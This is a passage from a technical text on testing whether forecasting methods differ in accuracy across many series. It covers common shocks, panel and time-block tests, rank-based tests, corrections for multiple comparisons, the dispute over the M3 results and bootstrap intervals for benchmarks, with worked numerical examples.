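If both methods are equally exposed to the shock, $\lambda_A$ equals $\lambda_B$ and the term in $f^2$ disappears. The middle term still contains the shock, but its sign varies across series, so it averages out over many of them. For example, if $\lambda$ is 2 for both methods and $f$ and every $u_{im}$ are independent with variance 1, one method's errors on two series have a correlation of 0.8, while the differentials for those two series have a correlation of zero.

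When the exposures differ, the term in $f^2$ has the same value for every series, so averaging over series cannot remove it. The exposures differ when the methods react differently to something that began before the forecast origin. If a recession is already under way, a method that extrapolates the latest fall will have different errors from one that forecasts a return to normal, and the difference will have the same sign for most series.

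It might seem that a shock after the origin always cancels, since neither method could have foreseen it. The museum example shows that it need not. One year ahead, the naive method forecast 121 thousand visitors and drift forecast 124 thousand. If attendance turns out to be $y$, the squared-error differential is

$$(y-121)^2 - (y-124)^2 = 6(y-122.5).$$

Suppose a thousand museums have these same forecasts. A wet summer that brings 5 thousand extra visitors to each museum raises the squared-error differential by 30 at all of them. The shock changes both methods' errors by the same amount, but drift forecasts 3 thousand more than the naive method at every museum, so the specific parts of the errors do not average zero, although the model assumes they do. Drift's absolute error is exactly 3 thousand smaller than the naive method's at every museum where attendance is above 124 thousand, and exactly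 3 thousand larger wherever it is below 121 thousand.

A common shock cancels in a comparison of two methods when both are equally exposed to it and each forecasts higher than the other on some series and lower on others. Before trusting a test that treats series as independent, an evaluator can check whether one method's forecasts are usually higher. Trend methods, for example, will often forecast above the naive method in a pool of growing series.

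Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, distinguish weak from strong dependence. Under weak dependence, the variance of the mean differential shrinks to zero as the pool grows, as can happen when only neighbouring countries affect one another. Under strong dependence, the variance stays above some positive value, as in the formula with a constant positive $r$. They show that common shocks in the forecast errors generally lead to common shocks in the differentials, whether the loss is absolute or squared error.

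### What one final block can test

When all the series end on the same date, as in M5, a single final block shows how the methods fared under one set of common shocks. The evaluator can still treat each series as one observation and compute

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\hat s/\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\hat s$ is the standard deviation of the differentials across series. How to interpret a significant result depends on whether the common shocks cancel.

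In the factor model, the mean differential of a very large pool settles at

$$(\lambda_A^2-\lambda_B^2)f^2 + \sigma_A^2 - \sigma_B^2,$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the specific part of method $m$'s errors. Suppose that method A is fully exposed to the shock ($\lambda_A = 1$) but has a small specific variance of 1. Method B is half as exposed ($\lambda_B = 0.5$) and has a specific variance of 1.75. The shock has mean zero and variance 1, so both methods have an expected squared error of 2 over many periods. In any one period, the result depends on the size of the shock.

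| Size of the shock in the period | Method A's mean squared error | Method B's mean squared error | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 | A |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Neither |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.75 | B |
| Average over all periods | 2.00 | 2.00 | Neither |

With 100,000 series, a test on one date would almost always find a significant difference. If the shocks are normally distributed, the test would favour A in about two periods out of three and B in the rest. Each result would be correct for its own period but would not show which method is better in general.

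In *Comparing forecasting performance in cross-sections* (2023), Qu and colleagues worked out when a comparison on a single date is valid, and applied the approach to analysts' earnings forecasts. Some of their tests condition on the common shocks, so the null hypothesis is equal accuracy given the shocks that occurred. If both methods are equally exposed to the shocks, this is the same as equal accuracy on average, and a single date is enough. In simulations with identical shocks for both methods, their single-date test rejected equal accuracy in 4% to 5% of cases at the 5% level. They left out its power results for designs where the methods had separate shocks, because it rejected too often there.

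A user may want to know how accurate methods are under one period's shocks, for example when choosing between them just after a financial crisis. A company choosing a method for the next five years needs to know average accuracy across periods. To estimate that from a single held-out block of dates shared by all the series, it has to assume that the methods are equally exposed to common shocks or that the period was typical.

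### Averaging across series at each date

When the hold-out sample covers many dates, the evaluator can let the movement of the average over time show how large the common shocks are. Let $d_{it}$ be the differential of series $i$ at date $t$, for $N$ series and $n$ dates, all at the same horizon. The evaluator averages across series at each date and then over dates:

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{it}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bar d_t.$$

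The panel version of the Diebold–Mariano test treats the averages $\bar d_t$ as if they came from a single series:

$$DM_{\text{panel}} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}},$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is the estimated long-run variance of $\bar d_t$. Whatever the series share at a date is already part of that date's average, so it shows up in the variation of the averages over time. Qu and colleagues prove that the statistic approaches the standard normal distribution for any pattern of dependence between series. They need only a bound on how extreme the averages can be, serial dependence that fades, and many dates. Akgun and colleagues arrive at the same statistic as the most general of several tests.

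The weak point is the long-run variance, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen dates. If the averages $\bar d_t$ are serially uncorrelated, as they may be for one-step-ahead forecasts, Akgun and colleagues replace it with their ordinary variance and take critical values from Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In their simulations, this works with as few as ten dates, even when half of the series have thick-tailed errors.

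### Grouping dates into blocks

Another way to avoid estimating the long-run variance is to split the dates into a few consecutive blocks. Qu and colleagues average the differentials over all series and dates in each of $K$ blocks, which gives $R_1, \dots, R_K$ with mean $\bar R$. They then apply an ordinary t-test to these few numbers:

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{K}\,\bar R}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(R_j-\bar R)^2}}.$$

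The threshold comes from Student's t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the block averages are independent and approximately normal. Long blocks make independence more plausible, because only the dates near a boundary are close to the next block. The blocks can have different variances, as when a turbulent decade follows a calm one, because at the usual 5% level this only makes the test more conservative.

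Suppose an evaluator has 24 monthly averages and groups them into four half-years with mean differentials of 0.08, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.11. Their mean is 0.09 and their standard deviation is 0.055, so the statistic is $2 \times 0.09/0.055 = 3.3$. The 5% threshold for four blocks is 3.18, so the result is just significant. The threshold rises to 4.3 for three blocks and 12.7 for two.

Qu and colleagues also use a sign-flip test, which reverses the signs of the block averages in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is larger in absolute size than the actual total. With three blocks, the eight possible combinations produce only four different absolute totals. If the methods are equally accurate, the actual total is the largest of the four a quarter of the time, which gives a p-value of zero. A p-value of zero from three blocks is therefore weak evidence.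 With five blocks, it occurs by chance 6% of the time.

### False rejections in simulations

Qu and colleagues tested how often these tests find differences that do not exist by simulating pairs of equally accurate methods 1,000 times for each combination of settings. In one design, the series fall into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own shocks, independent across groups and different for the two methods. All the components of the errors are moderately persistent. The next table gives the percentage of simulations in which each test rejected equal accuracy at a nominal 5% level. The time-block test splits the dates into five blocks.

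| Dates | Ignoring dependence, 50 series | Ignoring dependence, 100 series | Panel Diebold–Mariano, 50 series | Panel Diebold–Mariano, 100 series | Time-block t-test, 50 series | Time-block t-test, 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.1 | 74.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 49.4 | 73.4 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 42.6 | 72.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 41.5 | 69.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

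The test that ignores dependence between series allows for serial dependence within each one, but it still rejects a true null hypothesis in more than 40% of cases with 50 series and about 70% or more with 100. More dates barely help because they shrink the true variance of the mean and the test's estimate of it in the same proportion, so the estimate stays too small by the same factor. Adding series makes the test worse because each new series adds correlations that the test ignores.

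The exact rejection rates in the columns that ignore dependence should be treated with some caution, because they are higher than the described design should produce. The group shock and each series' own noise have equal variance, so the errors of two series in a group have a correlation of 0.5 and their squared-error differentials have a correlation of 0.25. The variance formula implies that a test ignoring this correlation would reject in about 28% of cases with ten series per group and 41% with twenty.

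The simulations of Akgun and colleagues fit the formula much better. In one of their designs, two common shocks affect all series about equally, which gives the differentials an average correlation of about 0.59. The table compares the rejection rates the formula gives for this correlation with those they found for the test that ignores correlation.

| Series | Effective number of series per date | Rejections expected from the formula | Rejections in the simulations, 10 to 100 dates |
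|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 43% | 43–49% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 57% | 57–62% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 72% | 72–74% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 80% | 79–82% |

The time-block t-test was also reliable in Qu and colleagues' other designs, including one with a shock common to all groups, except when errors were highly persistent and blocks were short. In the highly persistent design with 50 dates, it rejected in 11% to 12% of cases with ten blocks of five dates, but in 6% to 7% with five blocks of ten. The panel Diebold–Mariano test rejected in 25% to 28% of cases in the same design with 50 dates, and still in 13% with 1,000. A few long blocks are therefore safer when there are few dates and the differentials are persistent.

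### The price of using few dates

A test should detect real differences in accuracy as well as avoid false rejections. Qu and colleagues compared the tests' power to detect a real difference with 100 series and 50 dates. Among the tests with correct false-rejection rates, the time-block tests did about as well as the others or better. Using only the last date lost the most power. If the 50 dates are independent, a test on one date has a standard error about seven times as large as a test on all 50, so the difference in accuracy must also be about seven times as large to be equally easy to detect.

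Akgun and colleagues varied both the number of series and the number of dates. The next table gives the power of their t-test on date averages in a weak-dependence design, where only nearby series affect one another, and in a design where common shocks reach every series. The true difference also varies in size between the designs, so only changes in power within each design are comparable.

| Series | Weak dependence, 10 dates | Weak dependence, 20 dates | Common shocks, 10 dates | Common shocks, 20 dates |
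|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0% | 11.2% | 60.5% | 90.6% |
| 100 | 38.3% | 68.9% | 66.4% | 95.3% |

With ten dates and weak dependence, using ten times as many series raises the power from 7% to 38%. Under common shocks, it raises the power only from 60.5% to 66.4%, while doubling the number of dates raises it to over 90%. Adding series helps little in this case because correlation between them limits the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.59, ten series are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and a hundred to 1.7, so a benchmark organiser who expects common shocks should collect more dates before adding series.

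If dependence between series is weak, a test designed for weak dependence can detect smaller differences in accuracy. Akgun and colleagues offer one that gives less weight to the covariance between series that are far apart, geographically or economically. With ten series and 100 dates, it detected a difference in 71% of simulations, compared with 64% for the general test. Part of this gain came from rejecting too often, since its false-rejection rate was 8.7%, compared with 5.9% for the general test. With 100 series and common shocks, it falsely rejected equal accuracy in more than half of the cases. The test also requires the distances between series, which are rarely known in a competition that mixes retail sales with industrial output.

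They suggest testing the differentials for dependence between series, checking whether common shocks explain it, testing for serial dependence, and then choosing a test of accuracy. They acknowledge that this preliminary testing may affect the final result. An evaluator can instead use the general test from the start, with a modest loss of power.

### Grouping series instead of dates

An evaluator may want to know whether two methods are equally accurate within each region or industry. Qu and colleagues also apply their t-test to groups of series, using each group's average over all dates. This version assumes that the groups are independent. In the simulations with a shock common to all groups, it falsely rejected equal accuracy in 14% to 18% of cases with five groups and in 27% to 30% with ten. Removing the estimated correlation between the group averages before testing lowered the rate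 to between 4% and 6%, but reduced the test's power.

Akgun and colleagues found a different flaw in the group test. If method A is better by some amount in one half of the series and worse by the same amount in the other half, the hypothesis of equal accuracy in each group is false, but the group averages cancel in the numerator of the statistic. In their simulations of this case, the test's power fell towards zero as the sample grew. For the same reason, the time-block test can miss a difference in accuracy when one method was better before a crisis and worse after it. Both are best read as tests of the overall average.

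Their alternative uses the group averages jointly. With $\bar{\mathbf{D}}$ as the list of $G$ group averages over all $n$ dates and $\hat\Omega$ as the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the groups' date-by-date averages, the statistic is

$$C = n\,\bar{\mathbf{D}}'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{D}}.$$

If accuracy is equal in every group and there are many dates, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $G$ degrees of freedom. Differences in opposite directions cannot cancel, because each adds to the statistic. But $\hat\Omega$ has an entry for every pair of groups and is hard to estimate from short records. With two groups and ten dates, the test rejected falsely in about 15% of cases. In the design of Qu and colleagues, the false rejection rate at 50 dates was about 24% for five groups and over 50% for ten. At 1,000 dates, it was 8% to 9% for five groups and 10%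 to 11% for ten.

Tests that reshuffle data can also go wrong if they break up the dependence between the dates of one series. Guo (2026), in *RAEGL*, simulated 240 panels of countries in which labels such as region contained no useful information, although some countries had persistently higher values than others. The test compared the improvement from correcting forecasts by label with the improvement from reshuffled labels. When Guo shuffled the labels separately within each year, the test found a false improvement in 74.2% of panels. When Guo shuffled the labels between countries but kept each country's label the same in all years, the rate was 4.2%. Shuffling within years treats a country whose errors stay high for 16 years as 16 pieces of evidence about its region, when it is only one.

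### IMF forecasts against private and public rivals

Qu and colleagues used the tests to compare the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of economic growth and inflation with those of Consensus Economics, a London firm that surveys private forecasters every month. The data cover about 85 countries and outcomes up to 2019, in some cases from 1990, so the pool contains up to 30 years but far more country forecasts. For each year's outcome, they compared four forecasts from each organisation, made in April and October of the year before and of the year itself.

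In the next table, a positive statistic means the IMF had the lower squared error. The time-block test uses each year as a block, and the group test uses five groups of countries. The 5% thresholds are about 2.0 for the pooled and time-block tests and 2.8 for the group test.

| Forecast made in | Growth, pooled | Growth, yearly blocks | Inflation, pooled | Inflation, yearly blocks | Inflation, country groups |
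|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 0.98 | 0.70 | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| October of the year before | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| April of the same year | 0.93 | 1.00 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.28 |
| October of the same year | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.79 | 3.19 | 1.40 |

The tests find no difference for growth. For inflation, the IMF was more accurate on average, most clearly in forecasts for the current year, and the pooled and time-block tests agree on this. The group test finds nothing at the 5% level, partly because it has only five observations and partly because the advantage was uneven. In forecasts for the current year, the IMF did significantly better for the former Soviet countries and for a combined group of developing Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and slightly worse for advanced economies. (One of the three researchers, Ritong Qu, works at the IMF, though the paper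 presents its views as the authors' own.)

They also ran the single-date test on each year's inflation forecasts. For current-year forecasts, the IMF was significantly better in five or six years, while Consensus Economics was not significantly better in any year. For growth forecasts, the IMF had an advantage only in 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. An evaluator who had held out only 2008 could have correctly reported that the IMF forecast growth better that year, but the full record does not support that as a general claim.

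Qu and colleagues compared the IMF's growth forecasts with a simple time-series model that predicts each year from the previous one. With three time blocks, before, during and after the financial crisis, the sign-flip test gave p-values of zero, which they call very strong evidence for the IMF. This evidence is less convincing than they suggest, because equally accurate methods would produce the same result a quarter of the time. With yearly blocks, the t-test gave p-values of 0.18 for the April forecasts and 0.05 for the October ones.

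Akgun and colleagues compared growth forecasts from the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, which gave 551 differentials but only 19 years. They found strong dependence, with several common shocks that moved sharply around 2009. Even so, the test that ignores dependence and the general test gave similar p-values, 0.95 and 0.97, because underestimating the standard error matters little when the mean difference is almost zero. The OECD did no better than the IMF even though it published its forecasts in June rather than April and so had two more months of information. Separate tests for each country showed a difference at the 10% level in four of the 29, when about three would be expected by chance.

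The two studies disagree about whether the IMF's inflation forecasts beat simple benchmarks. Qu and colleagues found them far more accurate than the time-series model on squared error, with test statistics above 6. Akgun and colleagues, using 127 countries, found that a random walk was slightly but significantly more accurate than the IMF on absolute error, with no significant difference on squared error. Both studies allowed for common shocks, so neglected dependence cannot explain the disagreement. They used different countries and benchmarks.

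## Testing for differences in large pools of errors

The comparisons of growth and inflation forecasts covered at most 30 years, so the evaluators struggled to find enough evidence. Benchmarks with thousands of series, by contrast, produce so many errors that almost any difference will be significant under ordinary tests, including differences too small to matter to a forecaster.

### Why any difference becomes significant

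Suppose two methods differ in average loss by $\delta$, and the loss differentials have a standard deviation of $s$. With $N$ independent differentials, the t-statistic is typically

$$t = \frac{\delta}{s/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\delta}{s}\,\sqrt{N}.$$

The ratio $\delta/s$ depends on the methods and the data, but the evaluator chooses $N$. Unless $\delta$ is exactly zero, a large enough pool will make the statistic exceed 1.96.

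For example, suppose one method has a MASE of 0.94 and the other 0.93, and the differentials have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the next table, the observed difference is exactly 0.01 at every pool size.

| Independent differentials | t-statistic | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | −0.088 to 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | −0.021 to 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.000 to 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 0.007 to 0.013 |
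| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 0.009 to 0.011 |

The second method is about 1% more accurate in every row. The t-statistic is largest in the last row because the same small advantage is measured more precisely there. The intervals are more useful for choosing between the methods. If a forecaster would switch only for a gain of at least 0.02, the interval from 100,000 differentials shows that switching is not worthwhile, even though the difference is highly significant. An evaluator should report the size of the difference, with an interval, separately from its significance.

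When series share common shocks, $N$ in the formula becomes the effective sample size, which stops growing at some point.

In the marketplace study, Islam and Mohammed tested 24 methods against the production baseline on individual customers, and 23 differed significantly from it. They concluded that in a large enough panel, significance "stops carrying information".

### Treating each series as one observation

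One remedy is to average the errors within each series or data set and run the test on those averages. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) argues for this in machine learning. Repeated evaluations on one data set reuse much of the same data, which makes their variance hard to estimate. When the data set is the unit, the repeated evaluations only need to give a reliable average score, and the variance comes from differences between data sets. The sample size is then the number of data sets, often fewer than 30, however many held-out points each one contains.

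The following invented example shows a weakness of an ordinary t-test on these values. Three methods, A, B and C, forecast eight series, and each entry is a MASE.

| Series | A | B | C | A minus B | Rank of the difference by size | Ranks of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 5 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 6 | 2, 1, 3 |
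| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 7 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.25 | −0.04 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 8 | 3, 1, 2 |

B is better than A by 0.159 on average, but the t-statistic is 2.14, below the 5% threshold of 2.36 for eight series. If B's lead on series 8 had been 0.35 instead of 0.60, the statistic would have risen to 2.52 and the result would have been significant. The lead of 0.60 is an outlier that increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean.

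The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids this by replacing the differences with ranks. The evaluator ranks the differences from smallest to largest by absolute size, then adds up the ranks separately for the series that each method won. A won series 4 and 7, with ranks 1 and 2, so its total is 3. B's total is 33. If the methods were equally accurate, the two totals would usually be similar, and with eight series the smaller total would be 3 or less with a probability of only 0.039. B is therefore significantly better at the 5% level. Changing B's lead on series 8 to 0.35 would not affect the result, since that difference would still be the largest.

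With more than about 25 series, the evaluator can use a normal approximation. If $T$ is the smaller total,

$$z = \frac{T - \frac{1}{4}N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}},$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is below −1.96.

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the series are independent and that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their centre. The sign test only counts wins, so it does not need symmetry, but it has much less power. B won six of the eight series, and equally accurate methods would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

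Some researchers test each series and count only the significant wins. Demšar argues against this with the example of an algorithm that beats another on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of the wins but not all 1,000. The argument applies strongly to forecasting, where a single series rarely has enough held-out points to show a significant difference between two similar methods.

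### Ranking several methods

With more than two methods, evaluators often start with the Friedman test. They rank the methods on each series, with 1 for the lowest error, and compute each method's mean rank. In the example, the mean ranks are 2.00 for A, 1.25 for B and 2.75 for C. For $k$ methods with mean ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

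If all methods are equally accurate, their mean ranks should be close together and the statistic should be small. Here it is 9.0, above the 5% threshold of about 6, so the three methods are not all equally accurate.

The Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. For that, many evaluators use the Nemenyi test, which declares two methods different if their mean ranks differ by at least the critical difference

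$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of methods because there are more pairs to compare. At the 5% level, it is 2.34 for three methods and 3.16 for ten. In the example, the critical difference is $2.34 \times 0.5 = 1.17$. B and C differ by 1.5, so B is significantly better than C. A differs from each of the others by only 0.75, so neither difference is significant.

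Multiple comparisons with the best is a related procedure that is popular in forecasting. The evaluator usually draws an interval around each mean rank that extends half a critical difference in each direction. A method is significantly worse than the top-ranked method if their intervals do not overlap. B's interval runs from 0.66 to 1.84 and A's starts at 1.41, so A could be as good as B. C's interval starts at 2.16, so C is significantly worse.

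All these procedures assume that the series are independent of one another. They allow the methods' errors on the same series to be correlated, but if a recession affects 3,000 series, the errors will also be correlated across series. Ranking the errors doesn't remove this dependence, so the critical difference will be too small.

Using ranks does not solve the problem of large pools either. For ten methods, the critical difference in mean rank under the Nemenyi test is 1.35 with 100 series, 0.25 with the 3,003 series of M3 and 0.04 with the 100,000 series of M4. With 100,000 series, the difference between mean ranks of 5.00 and 5.05 would be significant.

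### When the other methods change the verdict

Another flaw of the Nemenyi test is that its result for two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) demonstrated this with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories.

In one of their examples, A and B each win ten of 20 data sets, always by the same margin, so any sensible test of the two alone gives a p-value of 1. The example then adds three more methods. On the ten data sets that B wins, all three fall between A and B. On the other ten, two of them beat both A and B and one loses to both. The mean ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4. The mean-rank test therefore finds a significant difference between A and B, although their own results have not changed.

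This can happen when a researcher compares an established method with a new one and several weaker versions of the new one. The weaker versions may also beat the established method wherever the new method does, pushing it further down the ranking, while the new method still ranks second wherever the established method wins. The extra versions therefore widen the gap in mean ranks in favour of the new method. Forecasting comparisons often include several members of one model family, so they can be distorted in the same way.

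Comparing more methods at once can also hide a real difference between two of them. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods whose true difference the sign test detected 94% of the time on 20 data sets. After they added three much better methods, the Nemenyi test detected that difference less than 5% of the time. In real results for seven classifiers on 54 data sets, the test found a significant difference between one pair in seven of the ten possible sets of four classifiers that included the pair, but not in the other three.

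Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon or sign test, then correcting for the number of pairs. This is good advice for a forecaster choosing between two methods, because the result depends only on those two.

### One origin per customer

Islam and Mohammed used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to rank their 25 methods on individual customers, treating each combination of a customer and a forecast origin as one observation. They included only the 10,341 combinations that every method could forecast, and the critical difference was 0.37. But a customer can appear at up to eight origins, and results for the same customer are correlated, so there were fewer than 10,341 independent observations.

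To check the effect, they repeated the test with one randomly chosen origin per customer. This left about a sixth of the observations, and the critical difference rose from 0.37 to 0.92. The ranking hardly changed. Across 20 random draws, its average correlation with the ranking from all the observations was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

The wider critical difference still affects how many methods can be separated from the best one. IMAPA, which is designed for irregular demand, had the best mean rank, at 10.33. Four other methods are too close to separate from it with a critical difference of 0.37, and six are with a critical difference of 0.92 and the same mean ranks. The marketplace data are therefore much more reliable for identifying a group of good methods than a single winner.

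Islam and Mohammed say that choosing one origin makes the observations independent by construction. This removes the dependence between results for the same customer, but customers who share an origin still go through the same six months, so 0.92 may also be too small. They also recommend the critical difference as a measure that does not inflate with the number of series. The gaps between mean ranks do not inflate, but the threshold for those gaps shrinks as the pool grows. In their own check, cutting the observations to a sixth made the threshold about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.5, times as wide.

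### Correcting for many comparisons

A benchmark with 21 methods has 210 pairs. If all the methods were equally accurate and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. With seven methods there are 21 pairs, and the chance of at least one false difference would be 66% if the tests were independent. Tests on pairs that share a method are not independent, so the figure will differ, but the risk is still much higher than 5%.

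One of the two error rates evaluators can control is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection in the whole set of tests. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold for each test at 5% divided by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. It starts with the smallest p-value, makes the threshold less strict after each rejection, and stops at the first p-value that fails (University of Auckland lecture notes). García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, describe more powerful procedures than the Nemenyi test for comparing all pairs.

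The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by comparing the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with $5\% \times i/m$. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then rejects its hypothesis and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value. The three procedures treat the same five p-values as follows.

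| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Differences found | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Someone screening many methods for further study can accept a few false rejections and may prefer Benjamini–Hochberg. A claim that one method beats all the others needs family-wise control, since a single false rejection would make it wrong. In the eight-series example, the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.039 for A and B is significant if the evaluator planned only that comparison. If the evaluator tests all three pairs, it exceeds the first Bonferroni threshold of 0.017.

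The top of a ranking should be read with caution even without a formal test. If ten methods are equally accurate and their average errors vary independently, the best one will appear about 1.5 standard errors better than the group average. An evaluator who tests the winner as if it had been chosen in advance ignores this advantage.

Correcting for the number of tests has little effect in a very large pool. Islam and Mohammed applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their 24 tests, and most of the corrected p-values were still below 0.0001. The correction guards against chance findings among many comparisons, but a tiny true difference can still be significant, and the correction does not fix a standard error that ignores dependence.

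### The dispute over the M3 results

Makridakis and Hibon, who organised the M3 competition, drew their conclusions in 2000 from average errors without testing whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. One commentary criticised this. In *The M3 Competition: Statistical Tests of the Results*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), including Hibon, then tested each method against the best one and against the mean of all the methods.

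The tests showed that some methods were significantly more accurate than others. They also confirmed the M3 conclusion that had caused the most controversy since 1979, that complex methods are not more accurate than simple ones. Makridakis and Hibon had concluded that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure, but Koning and colleagues found significant agreement between the measures. They also judged that the competition had not proved Makridakis and Hibon's claim that a combination of methods is better than the methods it combines.

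Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, objected to both revisions and to the use of such tests in general. On combinations, Armstrong argued that Koning and colleagues had tested the wrong hypothesis by asking whether the combination beat all of its components, including the best. A forecaster rarely knows in advance which component will be best, so the practical question is whether the combination beats a typical one. In M3 its error was 4.7% lower than that of the typical component. Armstrong also listed 30 earlier comparisons, in all of which combining had reduced the error, by 12.5% on average.

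Armstrong is right that these are different questions, but the 30 wins out of 30 are weaker evidence than they seem. The absolute error of an average of two forecasts can never be larger than the average of their absolute errors. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and if two errors have the same sign, the combination's error is their average. In the museum example, the naive method had an MAE of 5 and drift had 3, an average of 4, while the average of the two forecasts had an MAE of 2.25. The same holds for squared and percentage errors, so on most of the measures in Armstrong's list a simple average could not have done worse than its components did on average. Only the size of the gain is informative, which supports Armstrong's broader case for reporting sizes. The gain in M3 was 4.7%, smaller than in 27 of the 30 earlier comparisons.

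In discussing error measures, Armstrong again criticised the choice of null hypothesis and the neglect of earlier research. A significant correlation between two rankings only rules out that they are unrelated, which nobody had proposed. Armstrong and Collopy had found in 1992 that the choice of the most accurate method varied substantially with the measure, especially when there were few series. In the M4 and tourism results, the winner changed even when only the weights did.

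Armstrong objects to significance tests in general because readers and even journal reviewers misinterpret them, journals tend to reject papers without significant results, and the usual null hypothesis of no difference is rarely interesting. The tests can also lead to worse decisions. Armstrong cites a simulation by Goodwin and Lawton in which forecasters did better by always correcting judgmental forecasts for bias than by correcting them only when a test found the bias significant. A similar problem arises when a forecaster keeps a simple benchmark unless a rival beats it significantly, because the test then favours the benchmark. Costantini and Kunst (2021) simulated this practice in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* and found that adding a test often failed to improve the accuracy of the chosen model.

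Instead of tests, Armstrong recommends reporting the size of each difference with an interval, repeating studies and combining their results. Three researchers replied, including Herman Stekler, one of Koning's co-authors. According to Armstrong's response, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and readers misread them, but two rejected the claim that the tests are unnecessary even when properly used.

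There is a strong case against relying on p-values alone, particularly in large pools, but a weaker one for abandoning tests altogether, because the intervals that Armstrong recommends contain the same information. If a 95% interval for a difference excludes zero, the corresponding test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. An interval can also mislead in the same way as a test if its standard error ignores dependence. However, the interval also shows readers how large the difference might be.

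### Resampling the benchmark

Recent benchmarks often calculate such intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the results instead of relying on a formula. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, introduced a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, each of which combines a data set with a horizon and a set of forecast origins. A model's score on a task is its error averaged over all series and origins, so each model has 100 scores. The benchmark compares two models in two ways. The pairwise win rate is the share of tasks on which the first model has the lower error, with ties counting half. The pairwise skill score is the average percentage by which the first model reduces the error of the second,

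$$S_{jk} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{rk}}\right),$$

where $E_{rj}$ is the error of model $j$ on task $r$ and $R$ is the number of tasks. The logarithms ensure that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. In the eight-series example, B has a win rate of 75% against A and a skill score of 11%.

To obtain an interval, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the win rate and skill score on each of 1,000 such draws and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They score both models on the same tasks in each draw, so tasks that are hard for both do not add noise to the comparison.

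For the eight series, the method gives an interval of 37.5% to 100% for B's 75% win rate against A. The interval includes 50%, so the win rate doesn't show that B is better. With 100 tasks, a model has to win about 60 for its interval to exclude 50%.

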